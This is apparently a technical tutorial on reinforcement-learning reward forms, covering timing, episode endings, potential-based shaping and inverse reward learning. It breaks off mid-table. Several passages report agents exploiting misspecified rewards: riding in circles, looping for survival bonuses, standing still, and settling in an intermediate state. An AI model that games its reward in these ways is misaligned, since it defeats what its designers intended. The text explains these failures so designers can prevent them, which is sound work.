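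Suppose the machine with split bins can also drop an item into a reject tray, for a reward of 0. Each push uses electricity, which gives an immediate reward of −0.93, and a correctly sorted item gives a reward of 1. With an arrival reward, sorting an item brings 1 − 0.93 = 0.07, so the agent sorts. With a state-only reward, the 1 comes a step later and is discounted to 0.9. Sorting then brings 0.9 − 0.93 = −0.03, so the agent rejects every item.

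The best action changes for any cost between 0.9 and 1. At γ = 0.99 it changes only for costs between 0.99 and 1, so the mistake is less likely to matter but also harder to notice.

Dividing the delayed reward by γ corrects for the delay. In the state-only version, a correctly sorted item then earns 1.11, which is worth 1 after discounting. The electricity cost should stay the same because its timing did not change. Dividing both by γ would scale them equally and leave their relative size wrong.

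Ma and Yu's construction includes the same correction for the delay. Without it, policies would still rank the same by expected return, but their chances of reaching a target could change, because those depend on the size of the return. At γ = 0.95, an uncorrected one-step delay would reduce a return of 100 to 95, which is below a target of 98.

### More steps per decision

Inserting a state between each decision and its outcome doubles the number of steps. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or get 1.2 one decision later. With a discount factor of 0.9 per decision, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the agent should wait. If the designer inserts the extra states and still applies 0.9 at every step, the later reward is discounted twice. Waiting is then worth only 0.81 × 1.2 = 0.972, so the agent takes the reward of 1.

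Discounting by √0.9, or about 0.949, at each half-step restores the original choice. Busa derives this factor by expanding the equation for a state's value over two half-steps and matching it to the original equation.

The same problem arises, even if the reward form stays the same, when an engineer makes a robot decide more often. At 10 decisions per second and γ = 0.99, a reward's weight halves after about 6.9 seconds. At 20 decisions per second, the same γ halves it after about 3.4 seconds, so the robot becomes more short-sighted. The engineer can compensate by changing γ to √0.99, or about 0.995, and reducing any penalty per step. A penalty of 1 per original step becomes 1/(1 + √0.99) per half-step, slightly more than half.

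If only some decisions get an extra step, no constant discount factor works. The designer needs a discount that varies, such as γ on one half-step and 1 on the other. Some software allows this, such as TensorFlow's *tf_agents.trajectories.TimeStep*, which stores a discount for each step.

### When an episode ends

In many tasks, a run ends when the agent succeeds or fails. Each such run is an episode, and the state that ends it is a terminal state. Suppose the sorting machine handles one red item and then stops. The red state and the right bin are worth 0 and the left bin is worth 1. At γ = 0.9, the return depends on how the program treats the final state:

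| Treatment of the final state | Return for pushing left | Return for pushing right |
|---|---|---|
| State-only reward, program stops on entry | 0 | 0 |
| State-only reward, one more step in the bin | 0.9 | 0 |
| Arrival reward, program stops on entry | 1 | 0 |
| State-only reward, bin state repeats forever | 9 | 0 |

If the program stops as soon as the item reaches the bin, the agent never receives the state-only reward for being there, so it has no reason to prefer left. Under the other three treatments, the agent prefers left, but by different amounts, which matters once it has to weigh this reward against others.

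A fixed number of steps causes a similar problem. If a run stops after N steps, a state-only reward counts the states from s₀ to s_{N−1} and an arrival reward counts those from s₁ to s_N. The relation between the two returns gains a term:

G_arrival = (G_state − R(s₀)) / γ + γ^(N−1) R(s_N).

Since the agent's choices affect the last state, this term can change the ranking. For example, a two-step task might have two routes from the same start. One passes through a state worth 1 and ends in a state worth 0, while the other passes through a state worth 0 and ends in a state worth 3. At γ = 0.9, the first route has the higher return under the state-only reward, by 0.9, but the second has the higher return under the arrival reward, 2.7 against 1.

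The grid world from Russell and Norvig's textbook has been written with rewards on states and with rewards on transitions. Busa's version puts them on states: +1 for the goal, −1 for the fire and −0.04 for every other cell. Hahsler, in *MDP*, puts them on transitions, so the agent gets +1 or −1 on entering a terminal cell, −0.04 for any other move and nothing afterwards. Hahsler calculates a value of 0.745 for the start cell without discounting. With rewards on states, the value also includes the start cell's own −0.04, which makes it 0.705. Every other non-terminal cell's value is also lower by 0.04, so the best policy is the same.

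This agreement holds only if the state-only program counts the terminal cell's reward before it stops. Otherwise the agent only loses 0.04 per step, so its best policy is to finish as soon as possible. From the cell directly below the fire, that means going up into the fire. In Hahsler's version, going up from that cell is worth −0.70, while the best action, left, is worth 0.43.

### Indexing and what software returns

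Some authors write R_t for the reward that follows the action at time t, and others write R_{t+1}. Someone who combines a formula from one source with data from another can therefore match a reward with the wrong action.

Gymnasium is a widely used library for building training environments. Its step function takes an action, computes the next state, and returns an observation of that state and the reward R(s,a,s') (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024, *Gymnasium*). Its reset function, which starts an episode, returns an observation but no reward (Farama Foundation, *Env*), so the interface has no separate place for the reward of the first state. A designer who writes "reward = R(state)" inside the step function gets a state-only reward if the line comes before the state update, and an arrival reward if it comes after.

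Other software follows different conventions:

- gxm, a library of environments, pairs the reward R_i with the next state S_{i+1}.
- Waymo's driving simulator computes the reward from the state at the current time step and the action.
- TensorFlow's record stores a reward next to an observation, and both the step and reset functions return such a record.
- In Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, the step function can attach the reward to the observation it returns.

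When a reward and an observation share a record, a programmer can easily credit the reward to the agent's next action by mistake. In the sorting machine, the reward for pushing a red item left would be next to the observation "left bin", and the program would credit it to the action wait. With this error, a standard Q-learning agent cannot learn to sort if the state does not record the item's colour (see the section on enlarging the state), and dividing by γ does not help.

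Language-model training can have the same problem at the end of a response. In an example from Thinking Machines, the program gives a reward of 1 if the response contains the right answer. In the same step, it ends the episode and returns an empty next observation. The program has to calculate the reward from the response because the empty observation contains nothing to score.

### Real endings and time limits

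An episode can also stop because it has reached a time limit. Towers and colleagues call this truncation and distinguish it from termination, which depends on the state the agent has reached. Formally, termination corresponds to entering an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0.

The distinction between termination and truncation matters for Q-learning and other algorithms that use an estimated value of the next state. That value is 0 after termination, but after truncation the task could have continued, so the algorithm should still use its estimate. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step forever and γ is 0.9, so every state has a value of 10. If a time limit cuts off the run and the program treats this as termination, the estimate for the last step is 1 instead of 10.

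Earlier versions of the library reported both events with a single "done" signal. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why the developers split it in two. In July 2022, they checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a common form of Q-learning, and found that only one handled the difference correctly. They rejected designs that would have let old code keep running, because nothing would then have prompted users to fix it.

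When the time limit is part of the task, the episode terminates at the limit and the state has to include the time remaining. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car that must complete a set number of laps. If the race ends at the finish line, it doesn't matter whether the car would crash just after it, but if the program only stops the simulation there, the car should drive as though the race continued.

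### Reward bias in imitation learning

Whether a reward of 0 after the end of an episode encourages the agent to end it or to avoid ending it depends on the other rewards. Adding a constant c to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged when runs last forever. If an episode ends after T steps and the agent then gets 0, the constant adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return, so a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the added return is 1.9 for an episode of two steps and 6.5 for one of ten.

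*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this had affected adversarial imitation learning, a popular family of methods. These methods train a classifier, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a state-action pair came from an expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive. Many implementations implicitly gave absorbing states a reward of 0.

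In the example, an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent that goes back to state 1 once before finishing makes four moves instead of two. The move from 1 to 2 accounts for half of the moves in both runs, so D is 1/2. The move to the goal accounts for half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. With logarithms to base 10, the first formula gives a reward of 0.30 for the move from 1 to 2, 0.48 for the move to the goal and 0 for going back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's return is 0.77 and the looping agent's is 1.06. The expert's route has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73.

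They also trained an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They used the positive formula with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so the agent received the same reward for every step it survived. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. A good score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything from the expert.

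The bias had the opposite effect on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block quickly or push one block next to another. With 600 human demonstrations and the positive formula, the agent failed completely. It learned to imitate the demonstrations after Kostrikov and colleagues added an explicit absorbing state and let the discriminator learn that state's reward. If the reward is r, the state's value is r/(1 − γ), but computing it from this formula was much less stable than learning it step by step.

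Later work confirmed the problem and looked for simpler remedies. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) proposed a reward formula that favours neither survival nor termination. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) pointed out that the absorbing-state method turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires extra code around the environment.

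Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test, training more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. In five of the tasks, episodes varied in length, and longer episodes were associated with better behaviour. On these tasks, the positive formula performed much better than the others, but adding an absorbing state removed its advantage. This suggests that much of the advantage had come from rewarding survival.

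The mistake reappeared in methods that learn action values without a separate reward function. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) found that one such method, IQ-Learn, set the value of absorbing states to 0. In their test, a point had to reach a target without entering a zone that ended the episode. IQ-Learn did not penalise entering the zone enough and often missed the target, but the agent succeeded once the researchers set the absorbing state's value to r/(1 − γ). If r is −1 and γ is 0.99, that value is −100 instead of 0. The same formula had been unstable for Kostrikov and colleagues. It may have worked here because LS-IQ uses fixed target rewards, while a discriminator's rewards change during training.

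*RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ for high-speed drone flight and also treats absorbing states explicitly. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a large robot-control model with a learned reward. In simulation, they use the environment's success signal to trigger an absorbing state.

### Tests for timing errors

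These tests are quick to run on a small version of the task:

1. Calculate the return of one short run by hand in both forms. Give three successive states rewards of 1, 10 and 100, and let the episode end on entering the third. At γ = 0.9, the return is 100 for an arrival reward and 91 for a state-only reward that includes the last state. If the program reports 10, it has dropped the last state.
2. Set γ to 0. In the machine with split bins, the agent should still learn to sort under an arrival reward, but all its actions should tie under a state-only reward.
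3. If the reward mixes costs and benefits, construct a choice with a benefit of 1 and a cost halfway between γ and 1. The agent should accept it if both belong to the same step and refuse it if the benefit comes one step later.
4. Add the same constant to the reward of every step before the end. If the best policy changes, the length of the episode affects the result, and the designer should check that this is intentional. It is in a race, for example.
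5. Train one agent with a constant reward of 1 and another with −1. If either scores well on the real task, part of any later success may come from the way episodes end.
6. Stop the same run once by termination and once by a time limit, and print the estimated return for the last step. For the task that pays 1 per step, the program should print 1 for termination and 10 for the time limit.

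## Adding a shaping term: which forms of reward can hold it

An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may need many attempts before it gets any reward. Designers therefore often add reward for signs of progress, a practice called shaping, but this can change which policy is best. Potential shaping avoids this problem by scoring each step by the change in a number attached to the state. That score depends on the next state as well as the current one. Any transition reward can include it, and a state-action reward can include it if the designer knows the dynamics. A state-only reward can usually include it only in a form that gives no guidance.

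### The bicycle that rode in circles

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on one half of each circle and lost nothing on the other.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move earns −1, except the last, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 to the reward for every step forward between the four positions. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so the agent can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth. If the designer also subtracts 3 from the reward for every step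 back, the pair earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the shaping.

### Why potential shaping cancels

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) turned this repair into a general rule. The designer assigns each state s a number P(s), its potential, such as an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. The shaping term is

F(s,a,s') = γP(s') − P(s).

Over the first N steps of a run, the discounted shaping terms add up to

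[γP(s₁) − P(s₀)] + γ[γP(s₂) − P(s₁)] + γ²[γP(s₃) − P(s₂)] + … = γᴺP(s_N) − P(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with the same weight and opposite signs, so these terms cancel. If the run never ends, γᴺP(s_N) shrinks to zero and only −P(s₀) remains. Shaping therefore changes the return of every run from the same start by the same amount, and it changes the value of every policy by that amount too. If the start is random, the change in value is the average of −P(s₀), which does not depend on the policy, so potential shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies under any dynamics.

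In the sorting machine, let P be 1 in the left bin and 0 elsewhere. At γ = 0.9, shaping adds 0.9 to the reward for pushing an item left. It then subtracts 1 from the reward for the wait that follows. After discounting, that 1 is worth 0.9, so the two changes cancel. Shaping can speed up learning because the added reward comes straight after the action.

The ideal potential is the highest expected return from each state. With it, the best action in a state has an average shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative average, so the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. For the sorting machine with a reward of 1 per correct push, the ideal potential is 5.26 for the item states and 4.74 for the bins. A correct push then earns 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 − 5.26 = 0 and a wrong push earns −1, which is the reward constructed earlier to make the sorter optimal. A designer who already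 knew these values would have little reason to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. For a grid world in which a move succeeds with probability 0.8, Ng, Harada and Russell estimated it by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 and making the result negative.

They also proved a converse, that if a term F(s,a,s') does not have this form, adding it changes the best policy for some dynamics and some task reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the converse assumes nothing about the dynamics or the task reward, and that it allows for rescaling the whole reward or adding a constant.

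In outline, a shaping term F of any other form has different discounted totals on two routes with the same start, end and length. One can then build an environment where the agent must choose between these routes and the task reward slightly favours the one with the lower shaping total, so that adding F reverses the choice. Terms of other forms can still be safe in a particular environment.

### Endings, time limits and changing potentials

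If an episode ends after N steps, γᴺP(s_N) remains in the total. Suppose the sorting machine handles one red item and stops, with a reward of 1 for the left bin. If the right bin has a potential of 2 and the other states have 0, pushing right earns 1.8 and pushing left earns 1, so the shaping changes the best action. The standard fix, which later papers credit to Grześ (2017), is to set the potential of every terminal state to 0.

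When γ is below 1, giving all terminal states the same nonzero potential k can still change which policy is optimal, because the shaping term contributes γᴺk to the return, which depends on the episode's length N. A positive k rewards the agent for finishing early. In Klassen's row of positions, the goal can safely have a potential of 9 because it is the only terminal state and there is no discounting.

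Setting the potential to zero at terminal states preserves the best policy but can mislead an agent that is still learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses a grid in which the agent must reach a goal and avoid lava. One of its potentials is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to be −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, a step forward earns at most 0.12 in shaping. A step into the lava from there ends the episode and raises the potential from −0.5 to 0, so it earns 0.5. The discounted shaping total is 1 whether the episode ends in the goal or in the lava, but the agent has to experience whole episodes, or estimate their returns well, to learn that the totals are equal.

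Adding 1 to every non-terminal potential lowers the reward for stepping into the lava from 0.5 to −0.5. It also lowers the reward for stepping into the goal by 1, and for every other step by only 1 − γ. Such shifts do not affect the best policy, but Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025) found a measurable effect on learning with neural networks.

In the lava grid, the time limit of 324 steps can also end an episode in a state with a nonzero potential. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shaping reward left over is at most 3.9% of the largest potential. It disappears from the agent's estimates if the algorithm treats the limit as truncation, because the estimated value of the last state then includes the later shaping rewards that cancel it.

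A potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving its potential. The terms still cancel if the new potential used for s' in one step is also the number subtracted when the agent leaves s' in the next. Bahrpeyma warns that a program reusing stored experience can break this pairing if it recomputes the potential of the next state but keeps the old potential of the current one.

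None of this guarantees faster learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for example by steering exploration away from useful states. Training methods can also fall outside the theorem's setting. *TACO* (2026) uses differences in potential to give language models credit for using tools, but it normalises rewards within groups of responses, so it cites the theorem as support for the design and claims no guarantee for the complete method.

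### Fitting the term into a narrower reward

A transition reward can hold γP(s') − P(s) directly. For a state-action reward, the designer has to average over the next state:

F̄(s,a) = γ Σ T(s'|s,a) P(s') − P(s).

Averaging the shaping term over next states preserves the value of every policy, by the argument given earlier for any transition reward. If the action determines the next state, the averaged term equals the original, and Skalse and colleagues note that the shaping term for any potential can then be written as a reward of the form R(s,a). If the next state is random, the averaged term cancels on average but not in every run.

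Like any averaged reward, the averaged shaping term can also fail when the dynamics change. For the gate that sends items the chosen way with probability 0.9, with P again 1 in the left bin and 0 elsewhere, the term is 0.81 for pushing left and 0.09 for pushing right. The expected later deduction reduces both to 0.

If the gate's wires are swapped, the unaveraged term still cancels, but the old averages no longer do. An item pushed left now usually lands in the right-hand bin, where nothing is later subtracted, so pushing left gains 0.72 on average and pushing right loses 0.72. If the owner's task reward is 1 for an item in the matching bin, a red item brings 0.1 + 0.72 = 0.82 when the agent pushes left and 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18 when it pushes right, so the agent missorts most red items.

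For a state-only reward, F̄(s,a) must be the same for every action in s. The last part, −P(s), already is. The condition is therefore that

Σ T(s'|s,a) P(s') has the same value for every action a available in s.

All actions from a given state must lead to the same expected potential. The test for state-only tasks required the opposite, that the chosen action lead to a strictly higher expected v than the others.

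In the sorting machine, the push determines whether a red item goes to the left bin or the right bin, so the condition requires P(left bin) = P(right bin). Suppose the owner knows that most items will be red and wants the agent to try left first. A higher potential on the left bin would encourage this, but a state-only reward cannot hold the resulting shaping term. With equal potentials, the agent receives the same shaping for either push and in either bin, so it gets no hint to try left first.

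Splitting the bins by colour, which made the sorting task expressible with a reward on states, does not help here. "Red in left" and "red in right" still need equal potentials, because the agent chooses between them. A state-only reward has one number for each state, so the number for "red in left" would have to include both the potential added on entering that state and the potential subtracted on leaving it. The two have equal weight, so they cancel.

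No other choice of state-only term avoids the condition. Suppose a term G(s) gives every policy the same expected total from each state, and call that total V(s). The total doesn't depend on the agent's first action, so G(s) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s') must equal V(s) for every a. The expected V of the next state is therefore the same for every action, and G is potential shaping with P = −V.

With two actions in each of n states, the condition gives n equations for n potentials. Unless the dynamics have special structure, only constant potentials satisfy them all. A constant potential k just adds −(1 − γ)k to every reward. Shaping remains useful mainly where a choice is followed by a state with only one action, because the condition does not restrict where that state leads.

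### Plain bonuses and the means-and-ends example

Nothing later cancels a plain bonus on a state or an action. It adds the bonus times the occupancy to a policy's value, so the agent gains by collecting it as often as possible. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that giving a bonus only once, for reaching a milestone, prevents repeated collection but can still change which run the agent prefers, for example by making a detour worthwhile.

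One might hope that a bonus for useful intermediate states would at worst make an agent do the task much as a person would. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give a three-state counterexample:

- The common state has a reward of 0. The action "move" leads to the instrumental state with a small probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains where it is.
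- The instrumental state has a reward of −1. "Move" leads to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal has a large reward M. Despite its name, it does not end the run, and the agent always returns from it to the common state.

In the first two states, the agent can also choose "stay". Its objective is the average reward per step over an unlimited run.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one at the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. An agent that stays in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, the worst possible.

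Now suppose the designer gives the instrumental state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. Staying there earns 5 per step, while the full cycle earns only 105/102 = 1.03 per step. The goal gives a far larger reward per visit, but after each visit the agent is sent back and has to wait a long time.

| Policy | True reward per step | With a reward of 5 in the instrumental state | True reward plus potential shaping |
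|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move, then stay in the instrumental state | −1 | 5 | −1 |

Any reward above about 0.99 in the instrumental state has this effect. Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake more generally as replacing the true reward r with (1−β)r + βV, where V is how much being in a state improves the agent's long-run prospects. Here V is about 97 in the instrumental state and 99 at the goal, relative to the common state, so a β slightly above 2% is enough. They prove that for any fixed β > 0, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the worst policy optimal under the mixed reward.

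The same values of V would do no harm if they were used as potentials. An average-reward objective has no discounting, so the shaping rewards over N steps add up to P(s_N) − P(s₀). This total stays bounded however long the run is, so its average per step goes to 0. An agent that stays in the instrumental state gets the bonus once and no shaping reward after that.

But the true reward in this example depends only on the state, and a reward of that form cannot include the shaping term for these potentials. The agent can stay in the common state or try to leave it, and a state-only reward is the same for both actions, so the common and instrumental states need equal potentials. The same argument applies to the instrumental state and the goal, so the potential must be constant. A designer who wants to encourage the agent to enter the instrumental state must either use a more general form of reward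 or accept the risk of a plain bonus.

A reward learned from people's choices can contain the same mistake. If people judge short clips partly by the prospects from where the clip ends, but the algorithm assumes they judge only the rewards within the clip, the algorithm counts those prospects as part of the states' rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that with one-step clips and unlimited data, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this learned reward makes the worst policy optimal for any M above about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

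In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) connects this to an experiment by Christiano and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on people's comparisons climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stalled at the top. The theorems about the worst policy cover only the three-state environment, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever an agent can rarely revisit the most rewarding states but can easily remain in a promising one.

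### Potentials on actions

Potentials on states cannot tell the agent to push red items left and blue items right when the bins do not record colour. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) allowed the potential to depend on the action as well:

F = γP(s',a') − P(s,a),

where a' is the next action. The term needs a', so even a transition reward cannot hold it.

The terms again cancel except for −P(s₀,a₀), which depends on the first action. Let P be 2 for each correct push and 0 for everything else, with a task reward of 1 for each correct push. Pushing a red item left is worth 1 more than pushing it right, but the shaping subtracts 2 from the expected return of pushing left. An agent that picked the action with the highest learned value would choose wrongly. It has to add P(s,a) back before comparing actions, so the advice must affect both the reward and how the agent selects actions.

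Changing the starting estimates achieves the same result more simply. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, given the same experience, a learner whose action values start at P(s) makes the same updates as one that starts at 0 and receives potential shaping. The two also behave identically if their choices depend only on differences between action values. For advice about actions, the designer can start each value at P(s,a) without having to correct for it afterwards. These results apply to learners that keep a table of values, and they do not automatically carry over to neural networks.

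### Correcting an arbitrary bonus

Once the task reward is known, a shaping term can leave the best policies unchanged even if its total depends on what the agent does. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a term equal to the task reward, which doubles every return and so keeps the same policies best.

The ADOPS method starts from any bonus and corrects it only where it would change which actions are best. It estimates the returns from the task and from the bonus separately. If an action is worse for the task but the bonus makes it look at least as good as the alternative, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action is slightly worse again. If the bonus makes a good action look bad, ADOPS raises the bonus.

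Suppose the sorting machine's agent gets a bonus of 1.5 for every push to the left. This does no harm for red items, but for blue items it outweighs the task reward of 1 for pushing right. With exact values, the method would keep the bonus at 1.5 for red items and cut it to just under 1 for blue items. The agent could then still get a bonus for pushing left without ever preferring left for a blue item.

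In practice, the method has to use the agent's current estimates. The proof assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training does not settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would give a clearly preferable policy. Because the correction changes with the estimates, it is not a fixed function of s, a and s'.

Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. PBIM, an earlier method, subtracts all the bonuses in the last step of the episode and has to divide by γ once for every step to undo the discounting. At γ = 0.99 and with up to 4,500 steps, the final penalty reached around 10¹⁹, and the agent learned to stand still. PIES, another earlier method, gradually removes the bonus, and its scores fell as the bonus disappeared. All three versions of ADOPS did better than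 the earlier methods that preserve optimal policies. The version that phases in the correction as the estimates improve also did significantly better than the uncorrected bonus, in a statistical test with 20 runs of each.

### When the interface accepts only R(s) or R(s,a)

1. Check where the restriction applies. The reward function may receive only the state, while the training loop has both s and s'. The designer can then add γP(s') − P(s) between the environment and the learner. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* does this before the learning library's data collector reads the reward. No conversion is needed in that case.
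2. Set P to 0 in every terminal state.
3. If the interface takes R(s,a), add γ times the expected potential of the next state, minus P(s). If the earlier checklist for dropping s' advises against averaging, widen the interface or enlarge the state instead.
4. If the interface takes only R(s), test whether every action in a state leads to the same expected potential. If so, the formula in step 3 gives one number per state. This is safe, but check that it still provides some guidance.
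5. If the potential fails that test, insert a state with a single action into each transition, as in the earlier conversion, and discount by √γ per half-step. Add −P(s) to the reward in each original state and √γP(s') in the inserted state that leads to s'. The loan and the repayment then belong to different states. For a learner with a table of values, starting the values at P(s) is easier.
6. Set the task reward to 0 and calculate the discounted return of several complete episodes from the same start. Each should equal −P(s₀). If the term is an average over random next states, only the mean return should equal −P(s₀), and the designer should check it separately for several policies.

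## Inferring a reward from behaviour: what each form allows to be recovered

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations of a task, which is useful when somebody can demonstrate the task but nobody can write down a suitable reward. Copying the expert's actions would be simpler, but an agent that has the expert's reward can work out new actions when the environment changes. However, many rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment lead to different behaviour in another. Assuming a narrow form of reward leaves fewer candidates, but it may exclude the true reward.

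Cao and colleagues compare this to a problem the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. People change their decisions when a government changes its policy, so past behaviour is a poor guide to the effect of a new policy. To predict that effect, a forecaster has to know what people are trying to achieve.

### What errors reveal

An agent that always chooses the best action reveals little about its reward. A sorter that never makes a mistake shows that a correct push is worth more than a wrong one, but not how much more. Most of the theory therefore assumes an entropy-regularised agent, which maximises its return plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. It takes action a in state s with probability

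π(a|s) = exp( [Q(s,a) − V(s)] / λ ),

where Q(s,a) is the highest expected total after taking a in s, V(s) is the highest expected total from s, and both count the bonuses for randomness still to come. With λ = 1, an agent that pushes 90% of items correctly must value a correct push log 9 = 2.20 more than a wrong one. At 99%, the difference is 4.60.

Suppose the demonstrations are unlimited and cover every state, and the observer knows γ and λ. The observer can then determine the policy and the dynamics exactly by counting actions and next states. More data would not reduce any remaining uncertainty about the reward.

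### State-action rewards: one free number per state

Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. Substituting this into the formula for the policy and rearranging gives

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s').

V is the only quantity on the right that the observer doesn't know. Cao and colleagues proved that the behaviour doesn't constrain V. For any choice of one number v(s) per state, the formula gives exactly one reward, under which the observed policy is optimal and v is its value function.

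To see why, take the reward built from some v and let d(s) be the difference between the true optimal value under that reward and v(s). The equations for the optimal value imply that the largest d is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive, and that the smallest d is at least γ times itself, so it cannot be negative. Therefore every d(s) is zero.

The terms that contain v are potential shaping with P = −v, averaged over next states. Behaviour therefore determines a state-action reward up to potential shaping, which leaves one free number per state. Counting gives the same result. With n states and k actions in each, the reward has nk numbers, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1.

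The sorting machine has six state-action pairs, four for the pushes and two for waiting in a bin. The policy supplies two numbers, the probability of pushing left for each colour, so four of the six remain free. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 sorts 90% of items of each colour correctly. Both of these rewards explain its behaviour perfectly:

| Choice of v | red, left | red, right | blue, left | blue, right | left bin, wait | right bin, wait |
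|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in every state | −0.11 | −2.30 | −2.30 | −0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 in the left bin, 0 elsewhere | −1.91 | −2.30 | −4.10 | −0.11 | 2 | 0 |

Under the first reward, only the pushes matter. Under the second, the agent also gains from an item being in the left bin, but the reward for pushing left is correspondingly lower. If somebody rewires the machine so that "left" always sends items to the right bin and vice versa, the agent would still push "left" for 90% of red items under the first reward, but for only 20% under the second.

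Cao and colleagues point out that many earlier methods tacitly assume a constant V, as in the first row. This amounts to assuming that the expert considers only immediate rewards.

### Transition rewards: more freedom, and worse transfer

If the reward may also depend on the next state, the observer can learn only its average for each state and action. Skalse and colleagues proved that the policy of an entropy-regularised agent determines a transition reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, described earlier, which moves reward among next states without changing the average. They found the same ambiguity for a Boltzmann-rational agent, another common model of an imperfect expert, whose errors depend on how valuable each action would be if the agent acted perfectly afterwards.

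Eight transitions can occur in the sorting machine. Each of the four pushes has one possible result, and waiting in either bin can bring a red or a blue item. The policy still supplies two numbers, so six are free. Two of these come from redistribution, because after each bin the observer can raise the reward for a red item and lower the reward for a blue one by the same amount. With the unreliable gate, each push has two possible results, so there are twelve transitions and ten of the numbers are free.

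The behaviour also does not constrain the reward for a transition that cannot occur. In the reliable machine, a red item pushed left never lands in the right bin. If the rewiring makes this happen, the learned reward for that transition could be any number.

Depending on the next state helps a hand-written reward survive a change in the dynamics, but it leaves a learned reward undetermined exactly where the dynamics have changed. This is because reward can be redistributed among the possible next states without changing its expected value under the original dynamics. An appendix by Skalse and colleagues notes that this redistribution is impossible if the learned reward has the form R(s,a) or R(s). A designer can make up for a narrow form by adding states, but an observer may have no record of those states. Without that record, choosing a narrow form means assuming that the true reward ignores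 the missing inputs. If the expert cares where items land, a learned R(s,a) is an average over where they landed under the old dynamics, so it is outdated once those dynamics change.

### State-only rewards: whether one fits

A state-only reward may fail to fit the behaviour at all. For R in the formula above to be the same for every action, the changes in log π between actions must match the changes in expected v. Cao and colleagues proved that a state-only reward can explain a policy exactly when some v satisfies

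λ [log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)] = γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b)] v(s')

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b. These are equations, unlike the inequalities of the earlier test, because an entropy-regularised agent also reveals how much better one action is than another.

If a is "left" and b is "right", the right side for the sorting machine is γ[v(left bin) − v(right bin)] for both colours. A state-only reward therefore fits only if the agent pushes left equally often for red and blue items. The agent that sorts 90% correctly pushes left for 90% of red items and 10% of blue items, so no state-only reward explains its behaviour.

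Now suppose the agent pushes 71% of all items left, whatever their colour. The odds are then e^0.9 to 1, so at γ = 0.9 and λ = 1 the left bin must have a reward exactly 1 higher than the right bin. The behaviour reveals nothing else, and three numbers remain free:

- A constant added to every reward changes nothing.
- An amount added only in the red state changes nothing, because the agent cannot influence how many items are red.
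- An amount c added in both item states cancels if the observer subtracts c/γ in both bins, because items and bins strictly alternate.

| Form of reward | Numbers in the reward | Numbers the behaviour determines | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
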